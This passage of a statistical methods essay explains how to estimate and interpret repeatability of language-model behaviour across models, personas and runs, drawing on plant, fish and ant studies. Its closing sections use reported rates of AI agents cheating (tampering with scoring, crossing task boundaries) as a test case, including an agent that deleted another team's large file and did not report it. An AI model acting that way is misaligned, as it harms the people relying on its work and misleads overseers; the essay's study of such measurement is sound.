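where V_clone is the variance among clones, V_error is the remaining variance and r is the number of blocks, or plots, over which the researchers average. If a single tree has a repeatability of 0.36, this formula gives 0.93 for an average of 24 trees. The clones are no more distinct than before, only better measured. Someone who averages each language model's answers over hundreds of conversations will likewise get a value near 1 even if the models differ only slightly, and should say that it applies to averages. It does not describe how well one conversation predicts another.

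Plants can also have repeatable behavior. The sensitive plant folds its leaves when touched and later reopens them. *Sensitive plant (Mimosa pudica) hiding time depends on individual and state* reports that differences among plants accounted for between 41% and 75% of the variation in how long the leaves stayed closed, after adjusting for the experimental treatments. The unit was the whole plant, although a researcher interested in differences within a plant could have chosen the leaf.

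### Shoals and colonies

Biologists can treat a group as the individual in a repeatability study even when each member is also an individual. In *Group personality, rather than acoustic noise, causes variation in group decision-making*, Clark, Waples and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 72 female guppies to 18 shoals of four. Each shoal swam in a five-armed maze once a day for four days, twice with added white noise and twice without. Repeatability was 0.676 (interval 0.456 to 0.824) for mean speed, 0.714 for how closely the fish kept together, and 0.776 for how often one fish followed another into an arm of the maze.

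The team used the shoal as the unit for a practical reason. Its software could follow each fish during a trial but could not match individual fish across trials. A shoal, unlike a single guppy, met the requirement of re-identification because the same four fish stayed together in their own net between trials.

The result does not show why some shoals were faster. They may have contained faster fish, or the four fish may have influenced each other in a way that a different four would not. Clark and colleagues accept both possibilities. The members of a shoal may also have grown more alike while sharing a net for several days, which would add to the variance among shoals. Time together does seem to matter in sticklebacks. *Collective motion diminishes, but variation between groups emerges, through time* followed 12 groups of eight for four weeks and found that the groups became more distinct.

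For ants, there is also a biological argument for using the colony as the unit. *Regulation of Ant Foraging* points out that the colony is the unit that reproduces, so lasting differences among colonies can affect which colonies leave descendants. Maák, Trigos-Peral and colleagues (2020) estimated repeatability for both colonies and workers in *Habitat features and colony characteristics influencing ant personality and its fitness consequences*. They used 23 colonies of red ants and 227 marked workers that each took three kinds of test three times.

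| Behavior | Repeatability by colony | Repeatability by worker |
|---|---|---|
| Activity (distance walked) | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Aggression toward a dead stranger | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Exploration of a new box | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Meandering | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Speed of moving the young to a new nest | 0.41 | Not applicable |

Each behavior in the first four rows has two equally valid repeatabilities. The colony figure measures how similarly ants from the same colony behave, and the worker figure measures how consistently one ant behaves from test to test.

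The last row is a group behavior, so it has no value for single workers. Maák and colleagues tested each colony three times, each time taking a different set of 20 workers and 10 larvae, destroying their nest and timing how long the workers took to carry all the larvae to a new one. Some colonies were consistently quicker than others, even though the ants were different in each trial. Testing a language model in fresh conversations follows the same plan, since the researcher uses each conversation once but tests the same model repeatedly.

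Some behaviors are not repeatable even when the colony is the unit. In *Species-specific behavioural responses to environmental variation as a potential species coexistence mechanism*, colonies of all three ant species studied differed consistently in aggression toward strangers of their own species, but colonies of none of the three differed consistently in exploration. Not everyone agrees that repeatable group differences amount to personality. *Context-Dependent Plasticity in Social Species* describes an argument by Japyassu and colleagues that some self-organized groups, such as an isolated ant trail, are too simple for the term to apply. This objection is about terminology and does not change the variance estimate.

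### How far copies of a model resemble clones

*The Pando Problem*, an essay named after an aspen clone in Utah with about 47,000 trunks, argues that individuality in AI systems is often more like that of plants than that of humans. It also warns that AI systems differ from plants. These differences matter a good deal for repeatability.

A molly's body retains the effects of its past, so whatever made it faster than another molly on the first day could still affect it in week ten, along with anything that had happened to it since. Without a memory feature, fresh conversations that open with the same prompt start with no such history, so they are more like repeated trials of one fish than like different fish from one clone. The molly experiments give no reason to expect lasting differences among these conversations.

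Several models trained by the same recipe, each from different random starting numbers, would be a closer match to a brood of mollies. Each would have its own weights, which would stay the same from one test to the next. Agents that start as copies but keep separate memories are also a closer match, because each one carries its own memories into the next test.

Another difference is that AIs have no bodies and can copy, split and merge at will, as Arbel and colleagues observe. A biologist can produce another molly with the same genes but can't duplicate a seven-week-old fish together with everything it has experienced. A researcher can do the equivalent with a language model by branching a saved conversation. This gives better control than any fish experiment, but it removes the passage of time, which is part of what biologists mean when they say that a difference lasts.

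The botanists' problem of telling clones apart also applies to language models. Deployments that share a checkpoint are like distant stems of one genet, and an outside researcher usually has no equivalent of a genetic test to identify them. Counting each product as a separate model can therefore overstate the number of models in a sample.

Biologists name the level they are studying and replicate within it, and this practice also applies to language models. If a study runs 100 conversations with each of five models, it has 500 conversations, but k is 5 for any claim about how much models differ.

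## Calculating repeatability when units are nested or crossed

The simple mixed model has one grouping, so all variance except that from lasting differences among individuals goes into a single residual term. Data on language models usually have several groupings. A reply comes from one conversation, in one persona, on one set of weights, from one family of models, and each of these can add variance. A researcher who estimates these variances separately can calculate repeatability for any of the units from the same data.

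### Nested and crossed sources

One source of variance is nested in another when each of its levels belongs to only one level of the other. Weights are nested in families, since Llama 3 70B, for example, belongs only to Meta's family. A conversation is nested in the combination of weights and persona that produced it. Two sources are crossed when every level of one occurs with every level of the other. Personas are crossed with weights if all the models play the same characters, and items (questions or test messages) are crossed with weights if all the models answer the same ones.

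Crossing also lets a researcher measure an interaction. Suppose one model is blunter than most and sea captains are blunter than most characters. If this model playing a sea captain is blunter than expected from those two effects combined, the excess is due to the weights-by-persona interaction.

In an invented example, a researcher wants to know how bluntly language models disagree with a user who is wrong. Twelve open models, three from each of four families, play the same twenty characters, and each model has five conversations per character with a simulated user. The conversations differ until the user makes a mistaken claim, which is the same in all of them. From each conversation, the researcher samples two replies to the claim and scores both for bluntness. This gives 2,400 scores, which the researcher rescales to a total variance of 1.

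| Source | Place in the design | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Top level | 0.10 |
| Weights | Nested in family | 0.10 |
| Persona | Crossed with weights | 0.35 |
| Weights-by-persona | Interaction of the two | 0.10 |
| Conversation | Nested in a weights-persona pair | 0.05 |
| Sampling | Nested in a conversation | 0.30 |

The mixed model has one term for each row:

y = β₀ + F + W + P + WP + C + ε

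Here y is the score of one reply, β₀ is the overall average, and the other terms are the deviations due to family, weights, persona, interaction, conversation and sampling. All of them are random effects with their own variance. In lme4, a widely used package for fitting mixed models, the formula is

score ~ 1 + (1|family) + (1|weights) + (1|persona) + (1|weights:persona) + (1|conversation)

Every conversation needs its own label. If the researcher numbers the conversations 1 to 5 within each pair and uses only those numbers as labels, the software will treat all the conversations numbered 1 as a single conversation.

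The model has no term for items because every conversation ends with the same claim. With several claims, it would also need terms for item, weights-by-item and persona-by-item. The example assumes that families do not differ in how they play particular characters, which real data might contradict.

### Six repeatabilities from one set of data

Wilson describes R as the correlation among observations within any grouping factor. For data with several layers, R is therefore the sum of the variance components that two measurements of the same unit share when they have nothing else in common, divided by the total variance.

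| Unit | Shared variance | Total variance | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, across personas | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Persona, across weights | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Weights-persona pair | 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Conversation | 0.65 + 0.05 = 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Weights, with one persona held fixed | 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.65 | 0.46 |
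| Personas within one set of weights | 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.45 | 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.80 | 0.56 |

In the first row, the two replies come from the same model playing two different characters, so they share only the family and the weights. In the second row, models from different families play the same character. In the third row, the same model plays the same character for both replies, so they also share the interaction between model and character. In the fourth row, both replies are to the same saved conversation.

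The last two rows have smaller denominators. If every model plays only the default assistant, persona no longer varies and its 0.35 drops out of the total. The interaction also moves into the numerator, because a model that is unusually blunt as the assistant will be unusually blunt every time it is measured. R for weights therefore rises from 0.20 to 0.46, although the models are the same. The higher figure is correct for a claim about the assistant, but it doesn't show that the model that is bluntest as the assistant would also be bluntest as a sea captain.

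Psychologists get the same mixture when they ask the same people a question twice. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.612 between the two answers that 2,058 people gave to each of 49 items about four weeks apart, after subtracting each item's average. The stable part of an answer includes both the person's general tendency to answer high or low and their reaction to that particular item, which may not carry over to other items.

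The last row shows the quantity researchers calculate when they give one model many characters, as in *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) and *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026). In the example it is 0.56, almost three times the figure for weights across personas.

Nesting has a similar effect. If a researcher tested models from only one family, the family variance would drop out of both numerator and denominator, and R for weights across personas would be 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.11. This is the earlier problem of sampling only siblings. Half of the lasting variance among these models lies between families (ρ = 0.5), and it can't be measured by sampling one family.

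### Why one run per pair is too few

Software estimates the components by comparing mean squares, as in the one-way calculation. To keep the algebra short, combine family and weights into one variance V_W = 0.20, and take one reply from each conversation, so that conversation and sampling form a single noise variance V_E = 0.35. With p personas and n conversations per weights-persona pair, the expected mean squares are

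- for noise, V_E
- for the interaction, V_E + nV_WP
- for weights, V_E + nV_WP + npV_W

With n = 5 and p = 20, these come to 0.35, 0.85 and 20.85. Subtracting the first from the second and dividing by 5 gives V_WP = 0.10. Subtracting the second from the third and dividing by 100 gives V_W = 0.20.

With n = 1 there is no spread within a pair, so the first mean square cannot be calculated. The researcher has only the second, which is now 0.45, and cannot tell how much of it is interaction and how much is noise. R for weights across personas is still 0.20, because its calculation subtracts the whole 0.45. But R for a weights-persona pair could be from 0.55, if all of the 0.45 is noise, to 1.00, if none of it is. The true value in the example is 0.65.

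*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) examines how models decide complaints that two other models had rewritten in the styles of different personas. The three-way interaction between complaint, persona and rewriting model accounted for 38.9% of the variance within complaints. Each rewriting model produced only one version of each complaint per persona, so this figure combines any real effect of the persona with chance variation in the wording of a single paraphrase.

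Each repeat also has to be a newly generated response. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, asked language models to grade other models' answers three times each, to separate interaction from noise. At first, the service between Anand and the models returned a stored copy of the earlier response in 99.8% of cases, so the run-to-run variance appeared to be zero. Anand caught the fault because every newly generated response has its own identifier. Without a record of the identifiers, a researcher would probably have concluded that the graders were perfectly consistent.

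### Choices that change the denominator

At temperature 0, on fully deterministic software, the sampling variance of 0.30 disappears. If nothing else changed, the total in the example would fall to 0.70, and R would rise from 0.20 to 0.29 for weights and from 0.65 to 0.93 for a weights-persona pair. For a conversation, R would be exactly 1 by construction.

Other things usually do change at temperature 0, because it replaces a distribution of answers with the most probable one. Suppose half of all models answer "yes" to some question with probability 0.55, and the other half with probability 0.45, with "yes" scored as 1 and "no" as 0. When the software samples from these probabilities, the among-model variance is 0.05² = 0.0025 out of a total of 0.25, so R = 0.01. At temperature 0 the first half always answer "yes" and the second half always answer "no", so R = 1 even though the models are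 still almost the same. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) makes the general point that temperature 0 hides a model's uncertainty without removing it. For a claim about how models behave in use, the sensible temperature is the one at which people use them.

Prompt wording can matter even more. The researcher in the example used one wording of the mistaken claim, so a model's reaction to that wording counts as a lasting difference among models. Suppose a second round with many wordings shows that 0.12 of the 0.20 for family and weights depends on the wording, and that some wordings draw blunter replies from every model, which adds 0.10 to the total. R for weights across wordings is then 0.08 / 1.10 = 0.07.

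Such a drop is plausible. *The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 small open models and found that, for many questionnaire items, switching between equivalent prompts explained more of the variation in answers than switching among five personas. A study that uses a single wording can still report R = 0.20 if it specifies that the figure is for that wording.

Researchers can also deliberately remove a source of variance, such as a trial's time of day or an animal's size. They calculate an adjusted repeatability by entering that source as a fixed effect and leaving the variance it explains out of the denominator. Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth (2017), in *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient*, define repeatability both with and without the fixed-effect variance in the denominator, and call it "adjusted" only when that variance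 is above zero and left out. Speakman, Lloyd and colleagues (2021), in *Intertrip consistency in hunting behavior improves foraging success and efficiency*, adjusted for body measurements in 34 fur seals and explain that their estimates apply as if every seal had the same measurements.

A researcher can treat a second random effect in the same way. *Seizing opportunities*, a study of cockatoos and unfamiliar objects, calculates the repeatability of birds without the variance among objects, and the repeatability of objects without the variance among birds. In the language-model example, leaving out the variance among personas gives a repeatability of 0.20 / 0.65 = 0.31 for weights. The repeatability of 0.46 for a fixed persona has the same denominator, but its numerator includes the interaction as a difference among models, whereas the interaction is treated as noise here.

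Adjusting for a fixed effect can raise or lower R, because the effect may absorb variance among individuals as well as within them. In *Proximate determinants of the frequency of mosquito sounds*, where individual mosquitoes are nested in species, adding sex, age, wing length and surroundings to the model raised the repeatability of wingbeat frequency for species and lowered it for individuals. With language models, adjusting for the time of day would probably remove only noise, but adjusting for model size or developer could remove much of the difference among models. *Chiroptera Personality*, a guide to studying personality in bats, advises researchers to state which type of repeatability they are reporting.

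Dividing a trait by another measurement is a poor way to adjust for that measurement. Wilson simulated 1,000 data sets, each with 100 animals measured four times, in which a trait depended on body mass and did not otherwise differ consistently between animals. Dividing the trait by mass gave a median repeatability (R) of 0.397, because mass was repeatable. Entering mass as a fixed effect gave a median of 0.007. Counting hedging phrases per hundred words carries the same risk, since some models may write longer answers than others.

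Standardizing scores can remove the variance among models. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) standardized the scores within each combination of model and test format because the formats used different scales. This gave every model the same average, so the variance among models was necessarily zero. Hung therefore reports no coefficient for overall differences among models, and instead measures how consistent each model's ranking of outcomes is across formats.

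Many behaviors, such as refusing a request, have only two outcomes. Researchers usually analyze these with a logistic mixed model, which describes differences among individuals on an unobserved scale, the log-odds of a refusal. They commonly set the within-individual variance on that scale to the variance of the logistic distribution, π²/3 or about 3.29, rather than estimating it from the data. If the among-individual variance is 0.8, R = 0.8 / (0.8 + 3.29) = 0.20. The 2017 paper by Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth also gives an alternative to 3.29 that is always at least 4, and using 4 gives R = 0.17. Neither value is comparable to an R calculated directly from zeros and ones.

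### Averages and generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues published in 1972, gives educational researchers a general framework for these choices. Older test theory had a single error term. According to *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), generalizability theory divides the error into components for raters, test items and occasions. The object of measurement is the thing whose differences matter, traditionally a student, and facets are the conditions that vary around it. Anand makes the AI system the object of measurement and treats items, graders and repeated runs as facets.

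The theory has two coefficients, and both describe an average over several conditions. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives their general form:

Eρ² = V_object / (V_object + relative error)

Φ = V_object / (V_object + absolute error)

Relative error is the sum of the variances from interactions with the object and from noise, each divided by the number of conditions averaged over. Absolute error also includes the variance from effects that shift every object equally. Suppose the researcher in the example takes one reply from each model in each of p personas. The interaction, conversation and sampling variances add to 0.45, so the relative error is 0.45 / p. Including the persona variance makes the absolute error 0.80 / p.

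With one persona, Eρ² = 0.31 and Φ = 0.20, the same as the adjusted and unadjusted repeatabilities of weights. With twenty personas, they are 0.90 and 0.83. Eρ² suits a ranking of models that have all played the same characters, because a character who makes every model blunter does not affect the order. Φ is the right coefficient for claims about a model's absolute bluntness.

As with the poplar clones, averaging has raised the figure without making the models any more distinct. To bring Φ up to a target T, a researcher needs

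p = T / (1 − T) × (single-reply error / V_object)

replies. In the example the last ratio is 0.80 / 0.20 = 4, so a coefficient of 0.90 takes 36 replies per model, each in a different persona, and 0.99 takes 396. If the models were so alike that weights explained only 0.2% of the variance, 4,491 replies would still bring the coefficient to 0.90.

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, explain how easily averaging can inflate an ICC by accident. They measured how much language models' output changes when the input contains typos or missing words. To estimate the within-model variance, they repeatedly applied new random errors to one sentence at a time. Across 18 language models, the identity of the model explained only 0.7% of the variance for missing words and 4.6% for wrong characters. If they had used the variation in a model's score on a whole benchmark,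 the ICC would have depended on the benchmark's size, because averaging over more sentences reduces that variation and so raises the ICC. For one kind of model, the score moved by about 2.3% between repeats with 1,379 pairs of sentences, and it would move by about 0.7% with ten times as many.

Questionnaire data show a similar gap between single answers and averages. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.55 between repeated answers to single items, pooled over three items and 50 models. On a separate set of 35 repeated items, the correlation between each model's average answers was 0.915.

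Averaging over items cannot remove error from a facet that stays constant. In the wording example, 0.12 of the variance comes from the models' reactions to one wording. As the researcher averages over more personas and conversations with that wording, the 0.12 remains and the apparent coefficient approaches 1. If the researcher's claim is about wordings in general, the 0.12 is error and the true coefficient can't exceed 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.12) = 0.40. Raising that limit requires more wordings. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), unlimited items would raise the coefficient for models from 0.018 to only 0.021, while unlimited prompt formats would raise it to 0.541.

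Anand derives the same kind of ceiling for benchmarks on which a language model grades the answers. With one grader and unlimited items,

Eρ² = V_system / (V_system + V_system-by-grader).

Anand estimated the ceiling on the benchmark MT-Bench at 0.60 using nine graders, and at about 0.80 using only the six current ones. A coefficient therefore depends on which graders a researcher thinks could substitute for one another, just as R depends on which personas count as the population.

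Anand's 42 systems also show why the statistical model has to include nesting. They are 14 language models, each under three prompt configurations, so they resemble deployments more than weights. Systems that share a language model are unlikely to be independent. The analysis has no separate term for the language model, so it describes differences among the configured systems, not among 42 language models.

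Messing treats items and prompt wordings as random but models as fixed, arguing that researchers choose their models deliberately and seldom want to generalize to a population of models. This is reasonable for judging how accurate a particular benchmark score is. A researcher who treats models as fixed can still report how much the chosen models differ, but cannot estimate V_A for models in general.

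### ICCs over questionnaire items

Some studies report an ICC for a single model, even though one model has no among-model variance. The groups in these calculations are usually questionnaire items. The researcher gives a model the same questionnaire twice, puts each item in its own row with its two answers, and calculates

ICC = V_items / (V_items + V_W).

This ICC measures the stability of one model's answer profile, meaning whether the items that got high answers the first time also got high answers the second time. If two models both answer four items with 5, 2, 4 and 1 on both occasions, the ICC is 1 for each model, but the repeatability of models is zero because their answers are identical.

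Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024), in *Personality testing of large language models*, calculated ICCs of this kind for seven models, with five days between the two tests. They fairly describe the ICCs as measures of agreement over time, but these can be misleading even as measures of a single trait's stability. GPT-4's average conscientiousness score was 3.67 both times, but its ICC for that scale was 0.00 because its answers to individual items had changed, in ways that canceled out in the average. GPT-3 gave the same answer to every item about public self-consciousness both times, and its ICC was undefined because its answers did not vary between items.

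To estimate repeatability for models from such data, a researcher would calculate each model's scale score on each occasion, then group the scores by model. The data from Bodroža and colleagues would give two measurements on each of seven models, so the estimate would be based on a sample of seven, however many items the questionnaire had.

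## Whether a handful of frontier models is enough

The seven models that Bodroža and colleagues tested are a small sample, but a study limited to the most capable current models could not include many more. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. The tracker has reports on 78 model releases, 20 of which include results for a test of how often AI agents cheat. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, names seven developers in that test: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI, Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot.

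Three of the seven developers account for most of the 20 models. At least eight come from OpenAI and Anthropic, judging by the scores and rankings in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), and at least four more come from Google DeepMind, according to the tracker's own figures. Some of the models are closely related. Gray Swan tested both Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, which its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as an upgrade to Claude Opus 5. A researcher therefore has about 20 frontier models on a generous count, or about seven when taking only one from each developer.

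### The interval around R

A confidence interval shows how much such a sample can reveal. Suppose that the models' lasting deviations and the run-to-run noise both follow normal distributions. The observed ratio F = MS_A / MS_W then varies from study to study around

θ = (V_W + nV_A) / V_W = 1 + nR / (1 − R),

and F / θ follows the F distribution with k − 1 and k(n − 1) degrees of freedom. Let q₁ and q₂ be the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of that distribution. The 95% limits for θ are F / q₂ and F / q₁. Putting each in place of F in the earlier formula, R = (F − 1) / (F − 1 + n), gives the limits for R.

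With five models, 20 runs each and an observed R of 0.40, F = 1 + 20 × 0.40 / 0.60 = 14.33. For 4 and 95 degrees of freedom, q₁ = 0.1202 and q₂ = 2.924, so the limits for θ are 4.90 and about 119.3. The limits for R are 3.90 / 23.90 = 0.16 and 118.3 / 138.3 = 0.86. The same steps give the other rows below, all for an observed R of 0.40.

| Models | Runs per model | Total runs | 95% interval for R |
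|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 0 to 0.91 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.16 to 0.86 |
| 5 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.19 to 0.85 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 0.22 to 0.70 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.20 to 0.63 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 0.26 to 0.60 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.14 to 0.61 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 0.31 to 0.52 |

With five models, going from 20 runs to an unlimited number hardly changes the interval, since there are still only five averages. Even with unlimited runs, the upper limit for V_A would be 23 times the lower limit with five models and 2.2 times with 50.

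Three rows of the table cost the same 100 runs, and the narrowest interval comes from 20 models with five runs each. A standard approximation explains why:

variance of the estimate of R ≈ 2(1 − R)²(1 + (n − 1)R)² / (n(n − 1)(k − 1)).

For a fixed total number of runs, this is smallest when n is about 1 + 1/R, which means three or four runs per model if R is 0.40 and about 11 if R is 0.10. As n grows, the formula approaches 2R²(1 − R)² / (k − 1), which gives the number of models needed for a given precision even with unlimited runs. Estimating an R of 0.40 to within 0.1 either way takes about 45 models, and estimating it to within 0.05 takes nearly 180.

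The same arithmetic applies in ecology, where *A guide for studying among-individual behavioral variation from movement data* (Hertel, Niemelä and colleagues, 2020) recommends gaining precision by following more animals or measuring each one more often. It warns that precision is hard to reach when repeatability is low, which is common. Most of the studies it cites tracked 25 to 50 animals, and its worked example uses 35 elephants with between 54 and 245 weekly measurements each. The cost of tracking units limits the number of animals, and battery life limits the number of repeats. Language models can be measured repeatedly at little cost, but there are fewer than thirty frontier developers, and a larger budget can't add more.

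### What goes wrong with few units

A small sample gives a wide interval, and an estimate published without that interval can mislead in either direction. Suppose the true repeatability is 0.10 and each model has five runs. With five models, there is a 36% chance that MS_A will fall below MS_W and the estimated V_A will be zero. With 20 models, the chance is about 14%. A zero from five models is therefore weak evidence that models do not differ. Estimates above zero will, on average, overstate V_A.

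*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) suggests a minimum of about 20 language models for a stable variance estimate in a multilevel model. Lin borrows this figure from research on human participants and adds that no single cutoff suits every design. The minimum is reasonable, but a "stable" estimate can still be imprecise. The table's interval of 0.26 to 0.60 includes repeatabilities that an ecologist would call unremarkable and others that they would call high.

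Significance tests are also less reliable with few models. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, cite a minimum of about 50 clusters for a common method of correcting standard errors for grouped measurements. For panels of 11 to 20 models, they put the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12%.

Researchers who count conversations can overlook how few models they have sampled. Statisticians call this pseudoreplication, which means treating repeated measurements on a few units as if each came from a separate unit. Lin asks researchers to state what they are sampling independently before collecting data.

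Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, show how easily the two counts can differ. They gave six models word pairs in which either the user or the model supplied the second word, and later asked the models who had supplied it. When the questions came after a delay, accuracy was 66% for the user's words and 48% for the model's own. The error bars treat every simulated conversation as an independent participant, with 200 per model in each condition. They are a fair guide to how precisely the study measured these six models, but not to how far the result extends to language models in general, a question for which k is six. Four of the six are versions of Gemma 3, at two sizes, each with and without training that prepares a model to run on less precise numbers.

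A formula from survey sampling, the design effect, shows what 1,200 conversations with six models are worth for estimating the average behavior of language models. If n measurements share a unit and correlate at R, the effective sample size is

kn / (1 + (n − 1)R).

With R = 0.40, the 1,200 conversations count as about 15 independent ones. More conversations cannot raise this above k / R, which is 6 / 0.40 = 15. If R were 0.02, the same 1,200 conversations would count as about 240. Pseudoreplication therefore does more damage as R, the repeatability that the study sets out to measure, increases.

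According to Lin, language models' replies vary less than people's, and earlier researchers who put such data into a standard sample-size calculation got a far too optimistic answer. Lin recommends planning around the number of independent units instead.

### Cheating rates as a test case

These problems appear in real data from Gray Swan's cheating test. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion. According to Faisal, each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

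| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

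Suppose a researcher estimates how much frontier models differ using five of them: GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Neon, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Their rates have a mean of 25.3% and a standard deviation of 29.2 percentage points. The usual normal-theory interval for the standard deviation runs from 17.5 to 83.9 points. Its endpoints are the square roots of k − 1 times the sample variance divided by the chi-squared limits, which are 11.14 and 0.484 for four degrees of freedom.

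The upper limit is impossible. Rates lie between 0% and 100%, so their standard deviation in a population cannot exceed 50 points. It reaches 50 only if half the models always cheat and the other half never do. The formula can give a higher value because it assumes a normal distribution, which is unbounded. Converting the rates to log-odds removes the impossible values, but the interval for the standard deviation is still wide, from 1.3 to 6.4 on that scale. With five units, the upper limit is 4.8 times the lower on any scale.

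More runs per model would not help much, because measurement noise is already a small part of the spread among the models' cheating rates. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which implies a noise variance of about 3 squared percentage points, while the variance among the five rates is 853. Models that cheat about half the time are probably measured less precisely, but even a standard error of 10 points would mean a noise variance of only 100.

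The choice of models matters far more. News stories about a ranking tend to report its extremes, and these five models include the one that cheated least often and the two that cheated most often. Leaving out the models in the middle inflates the variance. The scores, ranges and rankings that Faisal and Gray Swan give imply that the standard deviation for all 20 models is between about 17 and 22 points, compared with 29 for the selected five.

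The effect on repeatability is just as large. Suppose each run scores 1 if the agent cheated and 0 if not, and a measurement is one run on a randomly chosen scenario. The variance within a model that cheats with probability p is p(1 − p), which averages 0.121 over the selected five. The variance among them is 0.085, so R is about 0.085 / 0.206 = 0.41. The same calculation for all 20 models gives an R between 0.19 and 0.27. A researcher who chose models to span the range of behavior would therefore get an R at least 1.5 times the one for the full panel.

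The results for another five models are very different. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes cybersecurity tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model attempted to cheat. The rates were 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI counted any step outside the task's scope or against its explicit rules as attempted cheating. It relied on an automated monitor that can miss cases, so the true rates may be higher.

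If all five models had 475 independent runs, R would be about 0.005, with an upper limit near 0.05. AISI's tasks and definition of cheating differ from Gray Swan's, which could explain much of the gap between 0.005 and 0.41. The choice of developers probably contributes too, because all five of AISI's models come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also made the seven models with the lowest rates in Gray Swan's test. A sample restricted to these two companies would miss most of the variance that Gray Swan found.

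### Models that share ancestors

The interval formula assumes that the models are independent draws from a population, but frontier models often aren't. Some share training text and base models, and some are trained on another model's output (distillation).

Suppose 20 models come from five families of four, and the lasting deviations of two models have a correlation of 0.6 if they are in the same family and zero otherwise. The design effect for the models' mean is then 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8. The 20 models are therefore equivalent to 20 / 2.8, or about seven, independent models for estimating the mean, and to about ten for estimating the total variance among models.

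Splitting that variance between families and models is harder. With four models in each of five families, the variance within families has 15 degrees of freedom, three from each family. The variance among families is estimated from five family averages, so it has four. Including eight models per family would raise the within-family figure to 35 but leave the among-family figure at four.

A researcher would normally have to estimate the correlation of 0.6 from the same data. If families are the individuals and models are the repeats, the F-based interval for this correlation runs from 0.17 to 0.94, even if every model's true average is known. The "about seven" could therefore be anything from five to 13.

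Separate developers do not guarantee independence either. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) cites earlier findings that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than their error rates would predict. To find a better guide to independence than the developer's name, Tieman and Markou collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much better a compression program could shorten two models' replies together than separately, after allowing for length and the mix of characters. Replies that compress well together share more structure.

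Pairs of models whose replies shared less structure by this measure also agreed on fewer wrong answers across ten unrelated sets of test questions. The partial correlation averaged −0.216 (interval −0.309 to −0.122) after controlling for similarity of meaning and for ability. This association is modest and concerns only errors on test questions. Two models that fail the same questions may still differ in how blunt they are or how prone they are to cheating.

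The relatedness of models has to be judged separately for each behavior. Google DeepMind made both Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon, but the first cheated in 62.8% of runs and the second in 8.0%. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as its upgrade, while OpenAI's two models in the table cheated at almost the same rate. For cheating, a correlation of 0.6 would therefore be too high for Google's models and perhaps too low for OpenAI's.

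Researchers can allow for shared ancestry by adding family to the mixed model as a separate level, as in the bluntness example, although with five families the estimate of its variance will be very uncertain. They can also leave out each family in turn and recalculate R. If R falls sharply when one family is left out, most of the apparent difference among models came from that family.

A third approach comes from biologists who compare species. Closely related species resemble each other, so a phylogenetic model gives each pair a correlation based on its position in the family tree. For language models, the covariance between the lasting deviations of models i and j would be V_A × aᵢⱼ, where aᵢⱼ is 1 for a model with itself and closer to 0 for more distant pairs. These aᵢⱼ values form the relatedness matrix, which researchers could fill in from published lineages for open models. For closed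 models, they would need to estimate relatedness from outputs. A measure like Tieman and Markou's is a plausible source because it uses prompts unrelated to the behavior under study, but nobody knows in advance whether models that produce similar text have similar dispositions.

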